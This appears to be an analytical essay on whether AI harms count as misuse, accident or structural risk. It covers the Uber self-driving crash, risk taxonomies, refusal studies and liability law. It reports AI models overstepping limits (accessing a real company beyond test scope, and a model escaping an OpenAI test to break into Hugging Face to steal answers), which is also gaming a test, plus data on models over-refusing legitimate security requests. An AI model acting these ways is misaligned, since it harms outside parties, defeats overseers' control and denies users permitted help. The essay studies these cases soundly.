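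Both gaps contributed to the harm. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The reruns suggest that Opus 4.7 would usually have left the real company alone if it had recognized that it lacked permission. How much each gap contributed varied by case. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a broken exercise and no way to leave it, and the people who set up the test bear most of the responsibility for that. Mythos 5 had much stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, but it did not change its behavior until someone stated this outright.

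The two gaps also need different fixes. Anthropic now advises its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." A configuration error can make the old wording false, and a model that finds a connection then has no instruction about whether to use it. The new wording applies whether or not the connection is open. But it works only if the model still obeys it several hours later, and the scope reminders' effect on Mythos 5 faded within three turns.

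### Harm from ordinary requests

Nearly all users will give an agent an incomplete account of the world, even though most will never give it a false one. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens then with computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. In one example, a user asks for help setting up an account with limited privileges, and the agent turns on password logins for the whole system, which makes every account easier to attack.

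The study defines an *unintended behavior* as unsafe conduct that departs from what the user wanted, even though the request and the surroundings are harmless. This excludes cases where a user asks for something harmful or an attacker plants instructions for the agent to find. It also excludes slips, such as clicking "Delete" when trying to click "Save." The agent must take coordinated steps toward the harmful result, typically because it has misread the request. The definition applies whether or not a program can intend anything.

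Jones and colleagues started with 66 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a standard test for such agents. For each task, a language model suggested plausible harms and slightly reworded the request to make them more likely. Other language models checked that the new wording was realistic and did not ask for the harm. This produced 361 starting points. An agent then carried out each request, and if nothing harmful happened, the system revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times.

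| Agent | System tasks with a harmful result | Tasks across several applications with a harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |

The percentages are shares of the starting points. For Claude 4.5 Opus, tested on a smaller sample, the rates were between 85% and 87%. Most harms were of low or medium severity. For Haiku, about one starting point in ten led to a harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical.

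These figures measure how often a persistent search could find a harmful result, not how often agents do harm in ordinary work. For Haiku and Operator, the table covers only tasks that had caused no harm in five attempts with the original wording. The automatic evaluator also flagged some harmless cases as harmful, and human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful cases they checked. The study does show that a request can be safe as tested and become dangerous after a small, innocent change in wording, so a handful of successful trials is weak evidence that the agent will be safe with the next user's phrasing.

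The dangerous wordings also led other agents to cause harm. The researchers took 117 that human reviewers had confirmed and tried each one three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the wordings led to harm at least once. Many left a limit unstated. A vague request to clean up files, for example, could lead an agent to delete far too much. A person would probably keep anything that wasn't clearly rubbish, but the agents did not reliably do so.

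## Where is the line between misuse and accident?

Stanford's course lists the stop sign with misleading stickers under accidents, although anyone who put them on a real sign would intend harm. A resulting car crash is misuse if we judge by that person's intent, but an accident if we judge by the intent of the people who designed the car's vision system.

The course gives a similar example of glasses that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for a celebrity. The stickers and the glasses both produce *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered to make a trained model make a mistake. These are harder to guard against than ordinary distribution shift. Suppose one sticker pattern in a million makes the system misread a stop sign. Dirt and graffiti would almost never fool the system, so it would look nearly perfect in ordinary tests, but an attacker who found the right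 pattern could use it repeatedly.

Researchers have not found a general defense against adversarial inputs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, note that more than 9,000 papers have addressed them in image classification. Yet anyone with full access to a classifier can easily find inputs that fool it. Attacks on real cars are less reliable. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than expected, possibly because many of these systems store the locations of signs they have detected.

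### Whose intent does the table count?

The course classifies fraud committed with a text generator as misuse, even though the generator's developers mean no more harm than a car's designers do. One possible rule fits both entries, though the course does not state it: the intent that counts is that of the person using the AI system. A fraudster uses the text generator to do harm. The person with the stickers isn't using the car, and the driver who is using it means well.

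| Case | Developer's intent | User's intent | Outsider's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing with a text generator | Good | Harmful | No outsider |
| Stickers on a stop sign | Good | Good | Harmful |
| Arrest at Kenwood High School | Good | Good | No outsider |

If only the developer's intent counted, all three cases would be accidents. If anyone's harmful intent were enough, the sticker attack would be misuse. Going by the user's intent gives the course's answers, but it means calling the sticker attack an accident even though it was deliberate, which would sound strange to anyone hurt in the crash.

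It can also be hard to find out who was using the system. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in by AI agents that had left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company called it an attack and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know which model was behind the agents. Less than a week later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a model that had escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests. The model was trying to steal the answers to the test (Willison, 2026). The break-in had looked like misuse by an unknown criminal, but in Stanford's terms it was an accident, although the damage to Hugging Face was the same.

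*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes examining the intent of everyone who chose the system's objective, trained it, deployed it, gave it instructions, or decided whether to correct it after seeing what it did, rather than one person's intent. Hilbert points out that hardly anyone intends the harmful output itself, and asks whose choices did most to make it possible. The approach suits the arrest at Kenwood, where the software's designers, the reviewers and the principal each contributed something different. It works less well for the stickers, because the person who placed them had no part in building, running or instructing the system.

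### DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues divide the risks of AI into four areas:

| Area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | It gives a convincing answer that it "knows" is wrong |
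| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | It overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of many parties, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | People gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI |

The stop sign case is also hard to classify. The person with the stickers never gave the car an instruction, so the crash is not misuse by this definition. It looks more like a mistake, because the driver wanted no harm and the system did not recognize the sign. But Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent most mistakes because mistakes involve no adversary. The person with the stickers is an adversary, and she will look for whatever the tests missed.

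This is less of a problem for Shah and colleagues than it might seem, because they group risks by what would prevent them and say that the areas can overlap. An engineer could treat the crash as both a mistake and an attack and use the remedies for each. The division is less helpful for deciding who is responsible. It also covers little of the harm that developers cause on purpose, since its definitions of misuse and misalignment both require that the harm go against the developer's intent. If a government built an AI system to attack civilians and used it to do so, the harm would fit neither definition.

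### Critch and Russell's six types

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, do include such governments. Their taxonomy covers harm to whole societies, and asks whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they acted deliberately. The answers lead to six types:

1. No single institution is mainly responsible, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes.
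2. The technology has a much bigger effect than its creators expected, and the effect is bad.
3. The creators expected a large benefit, but the result is harmful.
4. The creators are indifferent to the harm.
5. Criminals turn the technology into a weapon.
6. A state turns it into a weapon.

Critch and Russell borrowed the method from fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. Each question has answers that cover all the possibilities, so every case should have a place in the taxonomy. They admit that this alone does not make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

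If criminals put stickers on stop signs all over a country, the attack could fit more than one type in the taxonomy. It could be the third type, because the carmaker expected its cars to make roads safer, or the fifth, because criminals exploited the technology. If the carmaker knew about the weakness and sold the cars anyway, the fourth would fit as well.

Critch and Russell had the same difficulty with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that posted hateful messages after some users set out to provoke it. In a footnote, they write that Tay might be an example of the third type "or perhaps" the fifth. Microsoft meant well and some users did not, so the classification again depends on whose intent counts.

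The taxonomy's most useful addition is the fourth type, which Stanford's two levels of intent leave out. Critch and Russell imagine a company whose software learns to attract users by causing problems that only the company's products can solve. Some employees object, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds nothing because nobody can work out how the software makes its decisions. The managers do not want to hurt their users, so their intent is not bad in the way a fraudster's is, but it would be odd to call it good.

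### Can an AI system intend harm?

Shah and colleagues divide unintended harm into misalignment and mistakes, which makes the classification depend on what the AI system "knew." If the system knowingly caused harm, perhaps its intent should count too.

They use "know" in an unusually broad sense. A system's behavior is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a second program to detect it in the system's internal calculations. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the outside world. If a chatbot tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the harm is a mistake.

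By this standard, a lending program that rejects more people from a minority group because part of it responds to their status is misaligned, though few people would say it knew it was discriminating. The health-care software that used cost as a stand-in for medical need would also be misaligned, because the wrong target was part of its training, although in everyday language its designers made the mistake. Even the stop sign case might qualify, since the camera recorded the stickers and the weakness is in the trained model. "Knowing" in this sense is therefore mostly a guide to where to look for the fault. Engineers can find an intrinsic reason by examining the system and its training, but to find an extrinsic one they must also examine the situation in which people used it.

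Some researchers go further and argue that it makes sense to speak of an AI system's intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention mathematically, based on an agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. They use this definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning programs and language models from their behavior, though they acknowledge that ascribing intent to AI is contentious.

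The boat that circled the lagoon shows why the reasons for a program's behavior matter. If its designers retrained it in a version of the game where hitting the targets earned nothing, it would presumably stop circling, which would suggest that it had circled for the points. If they removed the other boats, it would presumably circle as before, so the collisions were only a side effect. A designer who knew this would change the points rather than try to make the program less aggressive.

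*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise sets aside consciousness and free will, and calls conduct such as pursuing an objective "functionally intentional behaviour". It argues that this concept could help people distinguish between sources of harm, much as courts distinguish a premeditated act from an unintended one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining something's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. It argues that if this is the most useful way to explain an AI system, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. It also reports the objection that a language model may contradict itself from one user to the next, which makes it harder to credit the model with stable beliefs.

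Critics reply that a system can behave as if it had intentions without having any. Part of the confusion comes from the word "intentionality," which in philosophy means being about something, as a belief or a sentence is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument that a language model's words are about the world because the model produces them by relating its internal states to things outside it. The paper replies that even if this is right, it does not follow that the model does so on purpose. It finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

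*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) adds that an agent is not morally responsible for a harm just because it helped cause it. The agent must also act from reasons and commitments and be able to recognize its actions as its own. Hilbert argues that the only intentions in today's machine learning are human, because a person always specifies the objective. A program may have a goal in the sense that its objective encodes one, but the intention belongs to whoever chose that goal.

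Hilbert's argument explains where an objective comes from, but it doesn't account well for goal misgeneralization. Nobody chose "follow the guide" as the goal of the program that kept following a bad guide to the wrong spheres. Yet we can predict what the program will do better by assuming it has that goal than by reading its objective. Hilbert answers that unexpected behavior can reduce the designers' responsibility without transferring any of it to the machine.

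I.e., the two camps are mostly answering different questions.

Engineers can speak of a system's intentions when that helps them predict its behavior or choose the right repair. In the reruns of Anthropic's incidents, for example, it mattered a great deal whether the model thought it had permission. This doesn't show that the system deserves blame. If an AI system's own bad intent could turn an accident into misuse, its developer would also have a convenient excuse.

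### Why is misuse hard to block?

Even when everyone agrees that a user's bad intent makes something misuse, the AI system receives only the user's request. A security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a flaw in a program. A developer could prevent all such misuse by making the system refuse every request, but then it would be useless, as Shah and colleagues point out.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten language models handle this problem. The researchers made three requests about each of 430 known software flaws: to find and explain the flaw, to demonstrate that it is real, and to turn it into a working attack. They counted all the explanations as safe and all the attacks as risky. For the demonstrations, three security experts judged how much work would remain for someone who wanted to do harm, and on that basis 157 were counted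 as safe and 273 as risky.

Five of the seven closed models, whose developers keep the trained model on their own computers, refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Even the best of the five, GPT-6 Astra, refused 28% of the safe requests, slightly more than the 27% that a model would refuse if it simply explained every flaw and refused everything else. The other two closed models helped with some risky requests and were poor at judging the demonstrations. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safe demonstrations and only 76% of the risky ones.

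The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hardly ever refused. On requests with checkable results, they succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe ones and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. An attacker can therefore switch to an open model when a closed one refuses, while the closed model's caution still hinders its honest users.

"Safe" and "risky" here describe the content of a request, not the person making it, so a criminal could make a safe request and a defender might have a good reason to make a risky one. The experts sometimes disagreed. When the researchers compared their ratings in pairs, about one pair in six had one "safe" rating and one "risky" rating.

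Explaining the purpose of a request doesn't reliably help, because the model can't check the explanation. In a smaller test, Saebo and colleagues added an explanation to each request, such as that the user worked on a security team. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with 53% of the safe requests when they included no explanation and 37% to 51% when they included one, depending on the purpose given. Another model became more willing to help with risky requests when they included an explanation.

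*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found a similar problem among users who were all honest. In 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber defense competition, language models refused 12.2% of the time. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit," compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them, which suggests the models were reacting to vocabulary.

Hugging Face had this problem during the July break-in. Its staff tried to analyze the intruder's actions with leading commercial models, but this required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The staff used an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker," but added that this was not an argument against having them.

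Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, suggest relying less on intent and judging a request by its technical content, including how much it would help an attacker, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users need such help. This would make decisions more consistent and make the tradeoff between preventing harm and helping legitimate users explicit. The tradeoff would remain, because some honest users will always need help that is usually too dangerous to provide.

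### Does a more obedient AI make misuse easier?

Refusals are one way to make a system follow its developer's wishes over its user's. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine what happens when AI becomes better at following someone's wishes in general. They focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities.

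An AGI with goals its designers did not intend might take power from humanity, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. The usual proposal for preventing this is to align the system with its designers or users. But alignment would also remove an obstacle for people who want to do harm. A would-be dictator could not carry out a long and complicated plan with an AGI that kept pursuing something else.

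Some philosophers hold that a fully aligned AGI is by definition open to misuse, since it does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that the risk depends on whose goals the system follows. Other people are at risk if it follows only its owner's goals, but less so if it gives weight to the interests of everyone it could affect. Alignment can also be partial, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not aligned enough to carry out a dictator's plan. They warn that a system could also be obedient enough to do great harm on someone's orders and still be likely to seize power.

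It also matters whether the system keeps up with changes in its operators' goals. A system that keeps their original goals after they change their minds would be of limited use to an operator who later turned to crime, but it might also resist correction. A system that always adopts its operators' latest goals is easier to correct but also easier to misuse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment methods probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse in practice. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including criminals, and only harmlessness limits misuse. Users often find ways around that limit, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove it cheaply. Developers, or a government that coerces them, could also use the same methods to give a model harmful goals.

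The results from Saebo and colleagues fit this argument in one respect, since the models that completed the most safe requests also completed the most risky ones. But the study measured only refusals and skill at one kind of task, so it provides little evidence about an AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion necessarily speculative.

They do not think the tradeoff is inevitable, and they do not recommend giving up on alignment, which might be worthwhile even if it always made misuse somewhat easier. Some measures could reduce the risks of both accidents and misuse. Less competition between companies and between countries would leave more time for all kinds of safety work, and outside experts could assess a system's risks before its release. The authors also favor research on robustness, which makes a system's behavior more stable without giving anyone finer control over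 it. A car that recognized a stop sign under any pattern of stickers would be less vulnerable to attackers and to ordinary dirt, but no more useful to a criminal. However, making a system with bad goals perfectly robust would also make it harder for well-meaning people to redirect.

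## Is a harm still an accident if someone should have foreseen it?

Suppose a company sells a program that tells people how urgent their symptoms are, and the program tells a woman who is having a heart attack to see her doctor on Monday. How much the company is to blame depends on what it wanted, what it knew and what it should have known. Lawyers often distinguish several degrees of fault, roughly as follows:

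| Harm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Someone acts in order to cause it | An employee with a grudge alters the program so that it gives this woman the wrong answer |
| Foreseen | Someone does not want it but is practically certain that it will happen | The company knows the program will miss some heart attacks, but releases it because the telephone service it replaces misses more |
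| Reckless | Someone knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway | Tests suggest the program often misses heart attacks in women, but the company releases it to beat a competitor |
| Negligent | Someone overlooks a risk that a careful person would have noticed | The company never checks how well the program works for women |
| Unforeseeable | No reasonable amount of care would have revealed the risk | The woman takes a new drug that disguises her symptoms in a way nobody has discovered yet |

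In the last four rows, the company would like the woman to get good advice. Stanford's table classifies harms only by whether the intent was good, so all four would be accidents, although most people would judge them very differently.

The rows are not strictly in order of blame. Foreseen harm can be justified, as when the program misses fewer heart attacks than the old service did, while recklessness by definition can't be justified. Some courts can treat a practically certain result as intended, so the harm in the second row would no longer count as an accident. The degrees are harder to apply to a company than to a person, because an engineer may know about a risk when the executive who approves the release doesn't.

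### The Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Uber's self-driving division had built the car from a Volvo SUV. A company operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

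The car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour when its sensors first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its mind about her repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
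| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the object's classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It therefore repeatedly lost the record of the woman's movement while she was walking across the road.

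The system also did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

This was a gap between the real-world task and the formal model, because people cross roads outside crosswalks and the software didn't properly allow for it. Uber had many chances to notice this. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber even trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course.

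After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions and to treat jaywalking as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognized the woman as a pedestrian, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. The simulation included several changes at once, so it doesn't show which earlier flaw mattered most.

### What the gap does not explain

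When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, because engineers were concerned that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

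Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies said the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

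Uber relied on the operator to brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward it. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her more slowly.

The operator's distraction was foreseeable. Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Yet supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras facing the operators, and about five months before the crash Uber had started sending out cars with one employee instead of two. The division had no safety department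 or dedicated safety manager.

Uber's plans wrongly assumed an attentive operator, so one could loosely call all this a gap too, but that would explain little. Uber chose the braking restrictions deliberately, and its remedies for the distraction had little to do with how the software represented traffic. It went back to two employees per car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

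The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The others were Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

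The NTSB does not assign blame. In the first table's terms, the operator looks reckless, because she knew the rule against phones and the reason for her job. Uber was at least negligent, and the 18 earlier cases suggest that it knew about part of the risk. Smart Cities Dive reported that Arizona prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

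### How the early accounts differ

Many descriptions of the crash rely on what investigators knew in the first months after it. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, and said the system was not designed to alert the operator. According to the final report, the software could brake fairly hard in some emergencies, and it did sound an alert, though far too late to help. The operator had also told investigators that she was looking at the car's display and that neither of her phones was in use, but records from the streaming service contradicted her.

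News outlets simplified the preliminary findings. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, wrote that the car did not slow down because its built-in emergency braking "was disabled." That was true of Volvo's system, but KQED's account leaves out that the software failed to predict where the woman was going, which used up most of the available time.

### When changing one person would not help

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used the Uber crash to argue that "accident" and "misuse" leave out an important kind of cause. Nine months before the final report, they wrote that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because an overly sensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The final report instead gives technical reasons,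 false alarms and radar interference. Both explanations could be true, since engineers anxious to impress someone have more reason to worry about false alarms.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that people who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to look at the last step before the harm. For misuse, they ask how to stop a malicious person, and for accidents, how an engineer could have been more patient, competent or careful. Both questions assume that the harm would have been much less likely if one person had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *structural* perspective starts from situations where that assumption is false because someone else in that person's place would have faced the same pressures and done much the same. They compare such a situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

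Their historical example is the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, European railway timetables were so tightly linked that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, trains that ran exactly as intended contributed to a catastrophe.

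AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to use them first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The resulting war would have started without anyone misusing an AI system or any system malfunctioning, and it might not involve any AI weapons.

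Competition can in turn influence the design of AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. A government could therefore understand the risk of accidents and still accept it.

The Uber crash fits this perspective only partly, because the woman would probably have lived if one person, the operator, had watched the road. But replacing that operator would have done little to reduce the risk from the whole fleet, because other operators used their phones too. Replacing Uber may not have helped much either. In 2019, only 16 companies had sent the federal government a voluntary report on how they kept their self-driving tests safe, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. A company that spent a year on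 extra precautions would have had no assurance that its competitors would do the same.

Whether a harm is structural can therefore depend on how one describes it. It is easier to find one person who could have prevented a particular death than one who could have prevented most deaths of that kind.

### Who assumes that designers mean well?

The 2016 research agenda defined an accident by comparing what a system did with what its designer intended. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the agenda's problems against real cases and concluded that this comparison leaves out much of what goes wrong.

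Raji and Dobbe argue, first, that researchers neglect engineering practice, the ordinary work of specifying, building, testing, integrating and maintaining a system. Their examples include the Uber crash and a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not recognize a truck and its driver relied too heavily on the software. They say that both products were effectively in public testing, so people should have expected failures, and what mattered was whether adequate safety measures were in place. They overstate the NTSB's finding about Uber when they call "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the crash, since the final report lists the operator's distraction as the cause. But the report's details support their broader point. The 2016 definition does mention implementation errors, but only those in machine learning, which excludes Uber's decision to send out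 one employee instead of two.

Another of their cases fits the older framework better, because it fairly clearly shows a gap between the real-world task and the formal model. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a tool based on IBM's Watson, meant to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy laws kept the tool from using patients' records, so its recommendations came from official guidelines and journal articles and were often too general to be useful. The tool also couldn't adapt to a new drug that had led doctors to revise their guidelines for lung cancer, because the drug's results covered only four patients with that disease. No doctor had enough confidence in the tool to use it on real patients. Raji and Dobbe add that sometimes the right response to such a gap is not to use machine learning for the task.

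Raji and Dobbe's second criticism is about power. The word "accident" suggests a designer who would be sorry about the result, but companies sometimes choose objectives they know are bad for other people. In 2009, a class action accused Netflix of exposing subscribers' private records in a contest to improve its recommendations. US law protects video rental records unusually well, and they doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that protection. They contrast the case with screen addiction among young people, which carries less legal risk and has had little influence on companies' decisions.

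The power to choose an objective also matters when nobody breaks a law. A designer can choose an objective while foreseeing that it will benefit the company and harm someone else. The objective then already expresses what the designer wants, so making the system follow the designer's wishes more closely would not help the person it harms.

Finally, a system can harm people before anyone uses it. Developers of face recognition need millions of pictures of faces, and Raji and Dobbe regard collecting them as a widespread violation of privacy. Companies pay workers poorly to label data, some of it graphic, and training large systems uses enough energy to affect the climate. A gap between task and model doesn't explain these harms, because they would occur even if the finished system worked perfectly. They also belong in a different row of the first table from most accidents, since a company that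 hires people to label violent pictures, for example, knows they will have to look at them.

Raji and Dobbe's paper is short, and they chose cases that showed the framework's weaknesses, so we cannot tell from it how often these weaknesses matter. It does show that asking what the designer intended is not enough, because the intention itself may be the problem.

### Does the word "accident" excuse developers?

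In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to dividing existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction, into accidents and misuse. He argues that calling a catastrophe an accident makes it sound unpredictable and absolves people who "should have known better." He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests that someone intended the harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something in between, in which somewhat selfish people accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He compares most of the risk to climate change and calls it structural.

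Many of those who replied understood the word differently. John Wentworth associates "accident" with an obvious risk that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes gave the example of someone who drives with his eyes closed on a dare and accidentally crashes into a shop. He also pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thinks that when a company's product fails and the failure is called an accident, people tend to blame the company, as they blamed Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. He thinks the word "structural" is more likely to suggest that nobody in particular did anything wrong.

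Others held views closer to Krueger's. Olivier Coutu noted that road safety experts are abandoning "accident" because people use it to avoid responsibility. Seb Farquhar thought the word implies an absence of negligence. He understood Krueger to mean that much of the risk could come from negligent but unintended events, for which "accident" would be the wrong word.

Krueger and Byrnes agree that developers can be badly at fault for a disaster they never wanted, but they disagree about whether the word "accident" conveys this. Krueger suggested that "unintentional" would usually be better. The same disagreement appears in the Uber investigation. The NTSB published its findings as an "accident report," but its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attached a statement that the crash "was not an accident," because it was predictable and avoidable. Landsberg supported the report's conclusions, so he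 was objecting only to the label.

When one participant proposed "recklessness" as an alternative to "accident," Rob Bensinger replied that researchers would notice they didn't feel reckless and conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. He thought the problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

The rest of the dispute is about what causes the risk, which a better word would not settle. Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point about blame, but worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Improving the most careless company would greatly reduce the risk if carelessness is the main cause, but not if competition is, because another company would soon take similar risks. The participants offered arguments and examples but no data, and the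 main cause may well differ between kinds of harm.

Byrnes did agree with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover every case. He imagined two countries that each order their AI systems to win a war. The systems obey so effectively that nobody survives. They would have done what their designers intended, and the countries would not necessarily have been villains.

### Where does the law draw the line?

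Lawmakers can avoid part of this dispute by asking what a company could have foreseen instead of what it wanted. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider means it for, as described in material such as the instructions, advertising and technical documents. It defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems.

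The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they can't ignore a danger just because the instructions forbid the use that causes it. "Misuse" in the Act does not require ill will, so it is closer to Parasuraman and Riley's meaning, in which an operator trusts a machine too much, than to Stanford's. The operator who watched television in a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018 would be a good example, although the Act did not exist then and does not apply there.

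The EU's new product liability rules depend even less on fault. They explicitly cover software and apply to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless, so even a careful manufacturer can be liable. Manufacturers can generally escape liability for some unforeseeable harm by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though individual countries may remove this defense.

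U.S. states are using older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state's claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. In a news release, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) also accuses the company of having "knowingly released" ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. One lawsuit can allege several degrees of fault, and the state may win on one even if it fails to prove another.

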